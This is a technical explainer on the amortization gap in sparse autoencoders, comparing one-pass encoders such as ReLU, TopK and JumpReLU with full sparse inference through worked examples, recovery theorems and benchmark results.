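# The Amortization Gap in Sparse Autoencoders: One-Pass Encoders Compared with Full Sparse Inference

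## Sparse codes, dictionaries and the encoder of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can interpret. At each layer, the larger network represents each word or word fragment as a list of numbers called the activation vector. The SAE rewrites this vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list called the dictionary. If the method works, each direction stands for one recognisable property of the text, such as its language or sentiment, and the weights show which properties are present.

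Choosing the right few directions is a search problem that predates language models. Classical sparse coding solves it by running an optimization for every input. An SAE instead computes its answer in one pass, with a single matrix multiplication and a simple nonlinear function, because optimizing separately for billions of activation vectors takes a lot of compute. The amortization gap is how much worse the one-pass answer is than the best answer available with the same dictionary.

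### Features in superposition

SAEs start from the usual working assumption that a model represents each feature, meaning each property it keeps track of, as a direction in the n-dimensional space of its activation vector x, and represents several features at once by adding their directions. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) fed a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image containing both. The first two activation vectors added up to something close to the third. The same happened with photographs of a dog, a cat and the pair together, and with ten further examples, but adding the raw pixels gave no such match. So few examples, each with only two objects, are thin support for the claim that everything in a network is linear.

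As an equation, the assumption is

x = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_m d_m = Dh,

where each atom dᵢ is a direction of length one, D is the matrix with the atoms as its columns, and the code h holds one coefficient per atom. Only a few entries of h differ from zero. The set of atoms with nonzero coefficients is the support of the code.

In superposition, a model represents more features (m) than its activation space has dimensions (n). An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, explain superposition as a network's use of these additional directions. Two overlapping features interfere with each other only when both are active, so there is little interference as long as few features are active at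 a time.

Recovering the code h from x is difficult, however, because with more atoms than dimensions, the equation Dh = x has infinitely many solutions. Sparsity singles one out, and compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives conditions under which this works. For suitably random dictionaries, the number of dimensions needs to grow only like k·log(m/k), where m is the total number of features and k is the number active at once. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a million features, with 100 active at once, need about 920 dimensions. This figure assumes that the formula's unknown constant is one, so it is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but many language models have layers several times wider.

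### The sparse coding objective

Given a dictionary and an input, sparse inference looks for the code h that minimizes

½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Some papers omit the ½, which only rescales λ. The atoms must have a fixed length, since otherwise training could lengthen every atom, shrink every coefficient, and lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

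The L1 penalty is a stand-in for the quantity that matters, the count of active atoms, written ‖h‖₀ and called L0. The other common form of the problem limits this count directly:

minimize ½‖x − Dh‖² subject to ‖h‖₀ ≤ k.

This version is closer to what people want, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) notes that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The L1 version is convex, so simple iterative methods reach its minimum, but its penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero, including those that should be large. This effect is called shrinkage.

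In both forms, D is given. Dictionary learning is the task of finding D from a large collection of activation vectors. Classical algorithms alternate between inferring codes with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to fit those codes.

### What the encoder computes

An SAE replaces the minimization by a formula. Its encoder and decoder are

h = σ(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dh + c,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity that sets most entries to zero. Each latent, the SAE's unit of description, owns one row of W (its encoder direction) and one column of D (its decoder direction, or atom). Training adjusts W, D and the offsets together by gradient descent.

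Variants differ mainly in σ. The original kind uses the ReLU, which keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and adds an L1 penalty to the training loss to keep the code sparse. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead use TopK, which keeps only the k largest scores. TopK makes the L1 penalty unnecessary, which avoids the shrinkage it causes, and lets the experimenter set L0 directly. Their TopK autoencoders also reconstructed better than ReLU ones at equal sparsity.

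TopK gives every input the same number of active latents, regardless of the input's complexity. BatchTopK lets this number vary. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the training procedure as pooling the scores from a batch of B inputs and keeping the kB largest, so an input can have more or fewer than k active latents. After training, a fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch, so that an input's code does not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

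JumpReLU has a threshold θ built in from the start. It leaves scores above θ unchanged and sets the rest to zero: σ(z) = z if z > θ, else 0, whereas a ReLU with a negative offset also reduces the scores that survive. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) trains JumpReLU with a penalty on L0 itself, using an approximate gradient because the function jumps at θ, and so also avoids shrinkage.

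With a ReLU or a JumpReLU, each latent's value depends on its own row of W and its own offset, and not on any other latent. TopK also computes each latent's score separately, but its last step keeps only the k largest scores, so whether a latent is active depends on the others. This dependence can be removed after training. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) takes a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 and replaces the TopK with a JumpReLU whose shared threshold leaves 64 latents active on average, which makes it possible to compute any one latent alone. An optimizer working on the sparse coding objective can't treat the atoms separately in this way, because the best coefficient for one atom depends on what the other atoms already account for.

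### Defining the gap

Write Q(h; x, D) for the objective ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ and f for the encoder. With the dictionary held fixed, the amortization gap on the input x is

gap(x) = Q(f(x); x, D) − min over h of Q(h; x, D).

Apart from the ½, this is the definition that Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) give in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, following O'Neill and colleagues. The gap is never negative, and averaging it over a dataset gives a single number for an encoder. A ReLU encoder can output only nonnegative coefficients, so for a fair comparison the minimum should run over nonnegative codes. For a TopK encoder, the natural comparison is between reconstruction errors at the same k.

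The term "amortization gap" comes from work on variational autoencoders, generative models whose encoder outputs, for each data point, a probability distribution over the hidden causes of that point. Such an encoder is "amortized" because the work of training one function is spread over all data points. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, asked why the resulting distributions fit badly, and divided the shortfall into two parts. The approximation gap is the part that remains even with the best distribution in the chosen family (Gaussians, say), because the family does not contain the true one. The rest is the amortization gap, which arises because the encoder does not find that best distribution. They measured it by optimizing the distribution separately for each of up to 1,000 images and comparing the result with the encoder's output.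 For their Gaussian models, the amortization gap was 1.34 of a total shortfall of 2.77 nats (a unit of log-likelihood) on handwritten digits, and 37.47 of 52.22 on a simplified set of colour photographs. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on pictures of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09 nats.

Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, plotted the same thing for one digit image and a model with only two hidden variables. The encoder's single pass landed near the peak of the objective, but gradient ascent ended higher after many steps. O'Neill and colleagues cite that paper for the term and apply it to SAEs, where the encoder outputs a sparse code instead of a distribution.

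A bad code can have three different causes, and the gap measures only two of them.

The encoder family may be too weak. Perhaps no choice of W and b makes σ(Wx + b) return the best code for every input. O'Neill and colleagues prove that this happens to SAE encoders under broad conditions. Or the family may contain a better encoder than the one that training found, because training stopped early, saw too little data or settled in a poor spot. If f* is the best encoder in the family for the given dictionary, the average gap is the sum of these two shortfalls:

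average gap = average of [Q(f(x)) − Q(f*(x))] + average of [Q(f*(x)) − min Q].

The first bracket is the training shortfall and the second is the family's. More training can shrink only the first.

The remaining cause is a wrong dictionary. If the atoms do not match the directions that the model uses, even a perfect optimizer returns coefficients for the wrong directions, so the amortization gap can be zero while the code is still wrong. For this reason, Barin-Pacela and colleagues treat the two problems separately, asking first when a known dictionary determines the code and then when the data determine the dictionary. In practice the problems interact, because an SAE learns its dictionary through its own encoder, and a weak encoder can shift the dictionary towards atoms it can detect. Cremer and colleagues saw a similar effect in variational autoencoders, where the decoder adapted to the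 limits of the encoder.

A bigger encoder might narrow the amortization gap without improving the model. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues that in variational autoencoders, an over-expressive encoder generalizes badly, and limiting its capacity can protect the whole model from overfitting. Whether this applies to sparse codes is an open question, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a small gap as a goal in itself.

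### Four atoms in three dimensions

A dictionary small enough to check by hand shows most of these points. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the axes of three-dimensional space, and let the fourth atom point diagonally between them, d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. There are four atoms and three dimensions, so the features are in superposition. Let the first two be active with strength one:

x = d₁ + d₂ = (1, 1, 0).

The correct code is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is the only nonnegative code for x with at most two active atoms. Every input has at most one such code. If two different such codes reconstructed the same input, D would map their difference to zero. Since d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = √3·d₄, that difference would be a multiple of (1, 1, 1, −√3), so one code would have larger coefficients than the other on d₁, d₂ and d₃. The other code's coefficients are nonnegative, so the larger three would all be positive, giving more active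 atoms than the two allowed. The argument fails if coefficients can be negative, because √3·d₄ − d₃ also equals (1, 1, 0).

The vector x therefore contains all the information needed to recover the code. The simplest way to try to recover it is to project x onto each atom.

| Atom | Contribution of d₁ | Contribution of d₂ | Projection score | True coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
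| d₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d₄ | 0.577 | 0.577 | 1.155 | 0 |

The absent atom d₄ gets the highest score. That score comes entirely from interference, because d₄ partly overlaps with each of the two active atoms, and the two overlaps add up to more than the score either active atom gets from its own presence.

An SAE with zero offsets and tied weights, meaning that each latent's encoder row equals its atom, computes exactly these scores. With TopK and k = 2, it would keep d₄ and either d₁ or d₂, whose scores are equal. If it keeps d₁, the code (1, 0, 0, 1.155) rebuilds x as (1.67, 0.67, 0.67), with a squared error of 1, although another two-atom code has zero error. With the factor of ½ included, the amortization gap on this input is 0.5. A trained encoder can have other rows and offsets, so this example illustrates the definition but is not by itself an argument against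 one-pass encoders in general.

### Lower objective, truer code?

The gap measures how far a code's objective is above the minimum, and the example shows that the code at the minimum can differ from the correct one. Take the L1 objective with λ = 0.1. The correct code (1, 1, 0, 0) has no reconstruction error and a penalty of 0.2, so its objective is 0.2. The minimum is about 0.1896, reached at roughly (0.873, 0.873, 0, 0.046). This code shrinks the two real coefficients and gives the absent d₄ a small one, because d₄ overlaps with both d₁ and d₂ and using it lowers the penalty. The spurious coefficient disappears as λ goes to zero, but the minimizing code is slightly wrong at any positive λ up to the point where d₁ and d₂ themselves drop out.

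Minimizing the number of active atoms can also select the wrong ones. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ were all truly active with strength one, the input would be (1, 1, 1), which √3·d₄ alone would reconstruct perfectly. Under both forms of the objective, that single wrong atom is a better solution than the three right ones.

Larger dictionaries can pose a worse problem, because reconstruction and sparsity together may not determine the code. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, any sufficiently sparse, continuous encoder has an alternative that reconstructs just as accurately but activates different atoms on a fraction of the inputs. They also give a condition that rules this out, roughly that any group of atoms that occur together in the data should be close to perpendicular.

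### Yardsticks

The measures that take the least compute need only the SAE and its inputs. L0 is the number of active latents per input, usually averaged over inputs. Reconstruction error is the mean of ‖x − x̂‖². Papers often report explained variance instead, which is one minus the ratio of that error to the total variance of the activations. Comparing errors means little unless L0 is equal, because a denser code generally reconstructs better.

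Loss recovered measures how well the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction x̂ replaces the activation x. If H is the model's ordinary prediction loss, H* its loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the activation, the score is (H* − H₀)/(H − H₀). A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction doesn't increase the loss. Even poor reconstructions can score well, because zeroing a layer damages the model so much that almost any replacement does better. Gao and colleagues scored 98.2% with an autoencoder of 16 million latents on GPT-4, but with the reconstruction in place, the model predicted only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

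None of these measures shows whether the latents match the true features, which are known only in synthetic data. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs learned items one to one with true ones to maximize their total similarity, then reports the average similarity. O'Neill and colleagues apply it to both codes and dictionary directions. The two scores can differ, since a good dictionary with a bad encoder gets a high MCC for its directions but a low one for its codes. F1 treats each latent as a detector for its matching feature. It combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present) into a score between 0 and 1.

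The most elaborate synthetic test so far is *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026). It places 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active per input. Some features are common and many are rare, some tend to occur together, and many form hierarchies in which a child such as "golden retriever" can be active only if its parent "dog" is. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, to reflect the view that a real language model always has more features than an SAE has latents. The highest F1 of any SAE was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for simple classifiers trained with the true labels.

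The benchmark also gives the clearest evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its input accurately without recovering the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared several architectures, including one whose encoder is matching pursuit, a greedy iterative algorithm that picks atoms one after another. This SAE explained the most variance but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that the stronger encoder was using accidental overlaps between features to reconstruct the input. Because each SAE learned its own dictionary, the result compares whole training methods and does not show that iterative inference gives worse codes when the dictionary is good.

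Two studies disagree about how Matryoshka SAEs rank on the benchmark. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs, which are trained so that each of several nested portions of the dictionary reconstructs the input on its own, had the best MCC. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked them last of four architectures on the same data, with an average best match to the true directions of 0.375 at k = 100, compared with 0.825 for TopK. That measure allows two latents to match the same feature, which MCC does not, but a reversal this large is probably due more to different training settings.

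The standard suite for real language models is SAEBench, by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), which runs eight kinds of test. Two of them, sparse probing and RAVEL, recur in work on encoders. Sparse probing takes a concept with labelled examples, selects the few latents whose activity differs most between positive and negative examples, and trains a linear classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy from a single latent suggests that the SAE has isolated the concept. RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, the experimenter edits the latents for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then checks that it still gives French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures whether the intended fact changed, the isolation score measures whether the other facts stayed the same, and the disentanglement score is their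 average. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs for the suite and found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve results on such tests.

The suite's scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the tests five times on one unchanged SAE with different random seeds. For a difference between two SAEs tested once each to be meaningful, it must be at least 0.035 in accuracy on single-latent sparse probing, 0.075 on RAVEL's cause score, and only 0.004 on its disentanglement score. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, was the most reliable test overall. Chanin also trained four close variants of one architecture three times each. On many measures, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

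## What a single-pass encoder can and cannot recover

A one-pass encoder cannot recover the exact coefficients of every sparse code, whatever its weights, and for some dictionaries it cannot identify the active atoms in every code. When atoms overlap little and the coefficients are similar in size, however, one pass identifies the right atoms on almost every input.

All of these results concern the matrix G = WD. When x = Dh, the encoder's scores, before any offset or nonlinearity, are Wx = WDh = Gh. The entry G_ij is the dot product of latent i's encoder direction with atom j, so it is the amount that one unit of feature j adds to latent i's score. The diagonal entries are each latent's response to its own feature, and the others are interference. Ideally, G would be the identity matrix.

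### The rank argument

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a one-pass encoder must have a nonzero amortization gap when there are more features than dimensions (m > n) and at least two features can be active at once. They assume a dictionary that would let some algorithm recover every sparse code, so the gap comes from the encoder.

In their version, coefficients can have either sign. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so they require the encoder to recover only the absolute values. This makes the theorem too easy to prove, because the encoder would fail even with one dimension per feature. If latent i scores 1 when its feature has coefficient 1, it scores −1 when the coefficient is −1, and the ReLU turns this into zero. The argument still works when coefficients are never negative, and that case is more informative about superposition.

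Suppose that ReLU(Gh) = h for every nonnegative code with at most two active features.

1. Activate feature j alone, with coefficient 1. Latent j must output 1, so G_jj = 1. Every other latent must output 0, so G_ij ≤ 0 whenever i ≠ j.
2. Activate features i and j together, each with coefficient 1. Latent i's score is now G_ii + G_ij = 1 + G_ij. Its output must still be 1, so G_ij = 0.
3. The same holds for every pair, so G is the identity matrix. Its rank, meaning the number of linearly independent rows, is m.
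4. But G is the product of W, which has n columns, and D, which has n rows. Such a product has rank at most n, which is less than m. This is a contradiction.

Superposition is compatible with step 1 alone. Three atoms in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, have dot products of −½. With tied weights, each feature pushes the other two latents below zero, and the ReLU removes this interference by setting them to zero. The problem arises in step 2, where the interference falls on a latent that should output exactly 1.

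### Offsets and other nonlinearities

O'Neill and colleagues state that the theorem extends to encoders with offsets. With an offset bᵢ, step 1 gives G_ii + bᵢ = 1 and step 2 gives G_ii + G_ij + bᵢ = 1, so G_ij is still zero. Latent i's score is then bᵢ on every input that lacks feature i. The output must be zero on those inputs, so bᵢ ≤ 0 and G_ii ≥ 1. G is therefore diagonal with no zeros on its diagonal, so it has rank m, which gives the same contradiction as before.

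JumpReLU leaves scores above its threshold unchanged, so step 2 again forces G_ij = 0. The diagonal entries must again be nonzero, because a latent's score has to differ between inputs with and without its feature. The same argument applies to BatchTopK with its fixed threshold.

Replacing the ReLU with a more complex function of the score doesn't help if coefficients can vary. If G_ij is not zero, two codes with different coefficients for feature i can give latent i the same score, because a difference in feature j's coefficient can offset the difference in feature i's. No function of that score can then return the correct coefficient for both codes.

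TopK compares latents with each other, but the values it keeps are still the raw scores. For exact recovery on all inputs with the same k active features, where k is at least two, the k scores it keeps must equal the coefficients, whatever positive values those take. This requires G to have ones on the diagonal for these features and zeros between any two of them. Every pair of features belongs to some such group, so G must again be the identity, and TopK therefore fails at exact recovery too.

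The theorem rules out only perfect recovery. It would hold even if the encoder's only error were one slightly wrong coefficient on one input, and it does not measure the size of the gap. A low-rank matrix can also be close to the identity. For example, with tied weights and random unit-length atoms in 4,096 dimensions, the off-diagonal entries of G are typically only about 0.016 in magnitude.

Whether missing the true code implies a positive gap depends on how the gap is defined. If the objective is reconstruction error with at most k atoms, and the sparse code is unique, then any other code with at most k atoms has a positive error, so an encoder that misses the true code has a positive gap. With an L1 penalty, the code that minimizes the objective differs slightly from the true one, so missing the true code doesn't directly show whether, or by how much, the encoder falls short of the minimum.

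### Finding only the support

Wrong coefficients do little harm if the support is right, because a least-squares fit on the selected atoms gives the exact values. A wrong support is harder to correct, and it can occur even with the dictionary of four atoms in three dimensions.

Recall that d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the axes and d₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Let every active feature have coefficient 1, with at most two active at once. Each input then has only one nonnegative code of that size, so the information is there. The fourth latent has an encoder direction w = (w₁, w₂, w₃) and fires when its score exceeds some level τ. Among the conditions it must meet are these:

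- It fires on d₄ alone: (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/√3 > τ.
- It is silent on each axis alone: w₁ ≤ τ, w₂ ≤ τ and w₃ ≤ τ.
- It is silent on each pair of axes: w₁ + w₂ ≤ τ, w₁ + w₃ ≤ τ and w₂ + w₃ ≤ τ.

Adding the three pair conditions gives 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) ≤ 3τ, so the score on d₄ is at most 0.866τ. If τ is zero or positive, this is no more than τ, and the latent does not activate on its own feature. If τ is negative, adding the three single-axis conditions instead shows that the score on d₄ is at most 1.73τ, which is below τ. So no combination of encoder direction and offset can meet all the conditions.

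The point d₄ = (0.577, 0.577, 0.577) is a weighted average of inputs that do not contain feature 4, with about 27% of the weight on the three axes and 73% on the three pairs. A linear score of an average equals the average of the scores, so if none of those inputs scores above the threshold, d₄ can't either.

This rules out ReLU, JumpReLU and every other function that never decreases as the score rises. A function that fired only in a narrow band around 1 could separate these particular inputs, because projecting onto d₄ gives 0.577 for a single axis, 1 for d₄ and 1.155 for a pair of axes. Standard SAEs do not use such functions, and this one would stop working if the coefficients varied.

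### Evidence that depends on other features

Real activations are noisy, so an encoder can at best report how probable each feature is. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves that one projection is generally not enough for this either. In its model, each feature is present independently with a known probability, and the activation is the sum of the present features' atoms plus Gaussian noise.

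Their Proposition 4.1 concerns any feature i whose atom is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other atom. For such a feature, no weights w, offset b and function f satisfy

f(w·x + b) = P(feature i is present | x)

for every input x. The function f can be anything at all, so this covers the band-shaped functions too. For almost every dictionary with at least two atoms in at least two dimensions, the result applies to every latent.

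The proof for two atoms is short. Take the log-odds of feature 1, which is the logarithm of the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The direction in input space along which the log-odds rise fastest is

d₁ − c(x)·d₂, with c(x) = s(a) − s(a − d₁·d₂).

Here s is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into probabilities, and a is the log-odds of feature 2 given that feature 1 is absent. When feature 2 is clearly present or absent, c(x) is close to zero and the best direction is close to d₁. When feature 2 is in doubt and the atoms overlap positively, c(x) is positive and the best direction tilts away from d₂. Because the best direction changes with the input, f(w·x + b) cannot match it for any f, since it varies only along the fixed direction w.

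This changing direction is the mathematical form of explaining away, which means lowering belief in one feature because another already accounts for the evidence. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate it with a wet lawn and a wet roof. Rain wets both, but a sprinkler wets only the lawn. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 10%. Vafaii and colleagues computed the exact probabilities, then searched numerically for the best encoder that uses a single projection for each cause. The lawn is equally wet in the two observations in the table.

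| Estimate | Roof evidence neutral | Roof wet |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, exact | 29% | 96% |
| Rain, best single projection | 22% | 96% |
| Sprinkler, exact | 29% | 3% |
| Sprinkler, best single projection | 14% | 6% |

A wet roof suggests rain, which would explain the wet lawn, so the exact probability that the sprinkler was on falls by a factor of nearly nine. The fitted encoder subtracts a fixed share of roof wetness from the sprinkler's score. That share is a compromise, so the estimate is too low when the roof evidence is neutral and too high when the roof is wet. Averaged over inputs, the encoder's estimates differed from the exact probabilities by 0.0216 nats, compared with 0.0085 for the iterative inference method that Vafaii and colleagues propose.

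They also prove, more generally, that if the atoms are weak enough relative to the noise, their iterative method ends with a strictly lower average error than any single-projection encoder can reach. Atoms of equal length are weak enough if that length is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. The proof does not establish how large the advantage is in general. It also does not apply to stronger atoms, because iterative inference can then settle on one of several competing explanations.

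### What the comparison in TopK adds

Vafaii and colleagues include ReLU, JumpReLU, gated SAEs with shared weights and fixed-threshold BatchTopK among the encoders their proposition covers. They exclude TopK because it compares latents with each other, so a latent's output depends on more than one projection.

The four-atom dictionary shows that this exception has practical content. Suppose that exactly two features are active on every input, each with coefficient 1. Use the axes themselves as the encoder directions of the first three latents, and give the fourth latent a constant score of 0.8. TopK with k = 2 then finds the correct support every time:

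| Input | Score of d₁ | Score of d₂ | Score of d₃ | Score of d₄ | Two largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ + d₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | d₁, d₂ |
| d₁ + d₄ | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.8 | d₁, d₄ |

The other four pairs follow by symmetry. The fourth latent's score does not depend on the input. This latent is selected whenever fewer than two axes have a high score, which is a crude kind of explaining away because two high-scoring axes account for the input and exclude d₄.

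The trick fails easily. On d₁ + 0.5d₂ the scores are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.8, so TopK keeps d₄ and drops d₂. On d₁ alone it still keeps two latents, including d₄. The coefficients are wrong even when the support is right, since d₁ gets 1.58 in the second row of the table. TopK can therefore do better than separate thresholds in some cases, but only by comparing scores contaminated by interference.

### When one pass finds the support

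The four-atom dictionary is hard because d₄ overlaps heavily with the other atoms. The usual measure of overlap is the coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between two different unit-length atoms. It is 0.577 for these four atoms and zero for perpendicular ones.

Consider an encoder with tied weights that keeps every score above some threshold, and let h_min and h_max be the smallest and largest active coefficients on an input with k active features. Interference on an active latent comes from the other k − 1 features, so its score is at least h_min − (k − 1)μh_max. An inactive latent receives interference from all k features, so its score is at most kμh_max. A threshold fits between the two if

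k < ½(1 + (h_min/h_max)/μ).

Iterative methods have a similar condition that does not involve the coefficients. Basis pursuit looks for the code with the smallest sum of absolute values that reconstructs x exactly. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks atoms one at a time and refits all the coefficients after each pick. A classical theorem guarantees that both recover the exact code whenever

k < ½(1 + 1/μ).

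If all active coefficients are equal, the two conditions are identical. With μ = 0.1, both allow five active features. If the weakest active feature is a third as strong as the strongest, the condition for one-step thresholding allows only two, while the other still allows five. Strong features can mask weak ones in a single pass, whereas an iterative method can account for the strong features first and then fit what remains.

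These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For the four atoms, ½(1 + 1/μ) is 1.37, so the guarantee covers only one active feature. Basis pursuit still recovers d₁ + d₂, because every other exact reconstruction has a larger sum of absolute coefficient values.

Guarantees based on coherence are also weak at the scale of a language model. A million random atoms in n = 4,096 dimensions have a coherence of about 0.12, so the guarantee covers at most four active features. Even the best possible arrangement of a million atoms has a coherence of at least about 1/√n, or 0.016, which raises the limit to 32. So this kind of guarantee cannot cover many more than √n/2 active features.

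### Guarantees for typical inputs

Interference is worst only when all the overlaps add in the same direction, and on most inputs some of them cancel out. Several theorems based on this cancellation show that one pass finds the right support with high probability.

The usual convention for describing overlap between features is the one used in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013), where a dictionary is μ-incoherent if no dot product between two different features exceeds μ/√n. *Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora et al., 2015) analyses algorithms that alternate between decoding the inputs and updating the dictionary. These work with up to roughly √n/(μ log n) active features per input, within a logarithmic factor of the limit known for incoherent dictionaries.

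Rangamani and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse Coding and Autoencoders*, prove a result about the ReLU encoder itself. They assume that each encoder direction is already within a distance δ of the true atom, and that active coefficients lie between a and b with mean m₁. The encoder subtracts an offset of

2m₁k(δ + μ/√n),

which is twice the interference that k features of average strength would cause if each overlapped as much as allowed. The ReLU's active latents then match the true support with probability at least 1 − exp(−2km₁²/(b − a)²). The probability of failure falls quickly as k grows, because the total strength of many active features is more predictable than that of a few. The thesis *A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021), which contains the same proof, spells out a further assumption: within a given support, the coefficients are uncorrelated.

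The theorem's conditions are strict. Suppose, for example, that 20 features are active, their coefficients range from 0.1 to 1 with a mean of 0.55, and the encoder directions are perfect. The bound on the failure probability is then about 3 in 10 million. But the offset is 22 times the allowed overlap, so a feature with coefficient 0.1 can exceed it only if that overlap is below about 0.0045. No set of a million atoms in 4,096 dimensions has a maximum overlap close to that small. The theorem shows that one-pass recovery is possible in principle, but we can conclude little from it about language models with many weak features.

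Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, reuse this probability bound for nonnegative codes and reach the same conclusion for a ReLU and for a hard threshold. In their setting, active scores stay above half of the smallest allowed coefficient and inactive ones below a quarter of it, so a threshold between these values separates them. For codes with both signs, they use a hard threshold on the size of the score, which can keep the negative scores that a ReLU would discard. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) likewise finds that a ReLU can recover sparse signals whose coefficients are nonnegative, bounded and independent.

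None of this contradicts the rank theorem. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their result covers every sparse code and requires exact recovery, whereas the earlier theorems assume a random distribution of codes and accept a small chance of error. Most of the earlier theorems also start with an encoder close to the true dictionary. Finding the support is also easier than finding the coefficients. An encoder that subtracts a fixed offset can activate exactly the right latents and still give all of them the wrong values.

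Training may not produce such a good encoder. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a closed-form solution for SAEs and conclude that SAEs generally do not fully recover the true features unless those features are extremely sparse.

### How many dimensions a linear reading needs

Compressed sensing has a stronger tool than coherence. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order s, with constant δ_s, if

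(1 − δ_s)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ_s)‖h‖²

for every code h with at most s nonzero entries. Such a dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. The difference between two k-sparse codes has at most 2k nonzero entries, so if δ_2k is below 1, two different codes can never produce the same activation vector. If δ_2k is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41, basis pursuit finds the right code for every k-sparse input. Random dictionaries meet this condition with high probability, which is where the k·log(m/k) rule comes from. When n is large, that rule allows far more active features than √n/2.

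One-pass encoders have no comparable guarantee. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) consider a linear map that must read each of m features to within an error ε, for every k-sparse code with coefficients between −1 and 1. They prove that the number of dimensions, n, must be at least of the order of k²·log(m/k)/log k, and that k²·log m is enough. The number of features can still grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, while a nonlinear method needs only about twice as many.

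The coherence argument gives a sufficient number of dimensions, n. If all overlaps between atoms are below ε/k, then k active features add at most ε of interference. Random atoms have overlaps this small once n is on the order of k²·log m/ε².

The proof that about k² dimensions are necessary makes the rank argument quantitative. The matrix G must be close to the identity, and a theorem of Noga Alon gives a lower bound on the rank of any matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere. If n is too small, every large group of features must therefore contain an interfering pair, with an entry above ε/k in absolute value. A counting argument then shows that some latent has 2k features interfering with it. At least k of these push its score in the same direction, so an input with exactly k of those features active produces an error above ε.

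Garg and colleagues show that the same lower limit holds if features are either on or off and each latent only has to fall on the correct side of its own threshold. Adding an offset and any increasing activation function does not change the limit. The four-atom example is a small case of this failure.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare their estimate of 920 dimensions, for a million features with 100 active at once, with a figure for linear reading. The table also includes a requirement weaker than recovering every code.

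| Requirement | Dimensions, up to a constant | With the constant set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, every sparse code | k·log(m/k) | 920 |
| Linear reading, every sparse code | k²·log(m/k)/log k | 20,000 |
| Linear reading, one support fixed in advance | k·log m | 1,400 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that a typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, far fewer than 20,000, but the 20,000 is as rough an estimate as the 920. Garg and colleagues give explicit constants for the construction they use to show that k²·log m is enough. With an allowed error of ½, their construction requires more than two million dimensions for this example, while one million would be enough to give each feature its own dimension.

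The last row of the table comes from Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*. Vompa fixes the active features first and then draws the atoms at random. Without noise, all scores are within ε of the true coefficients, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2m/δ).

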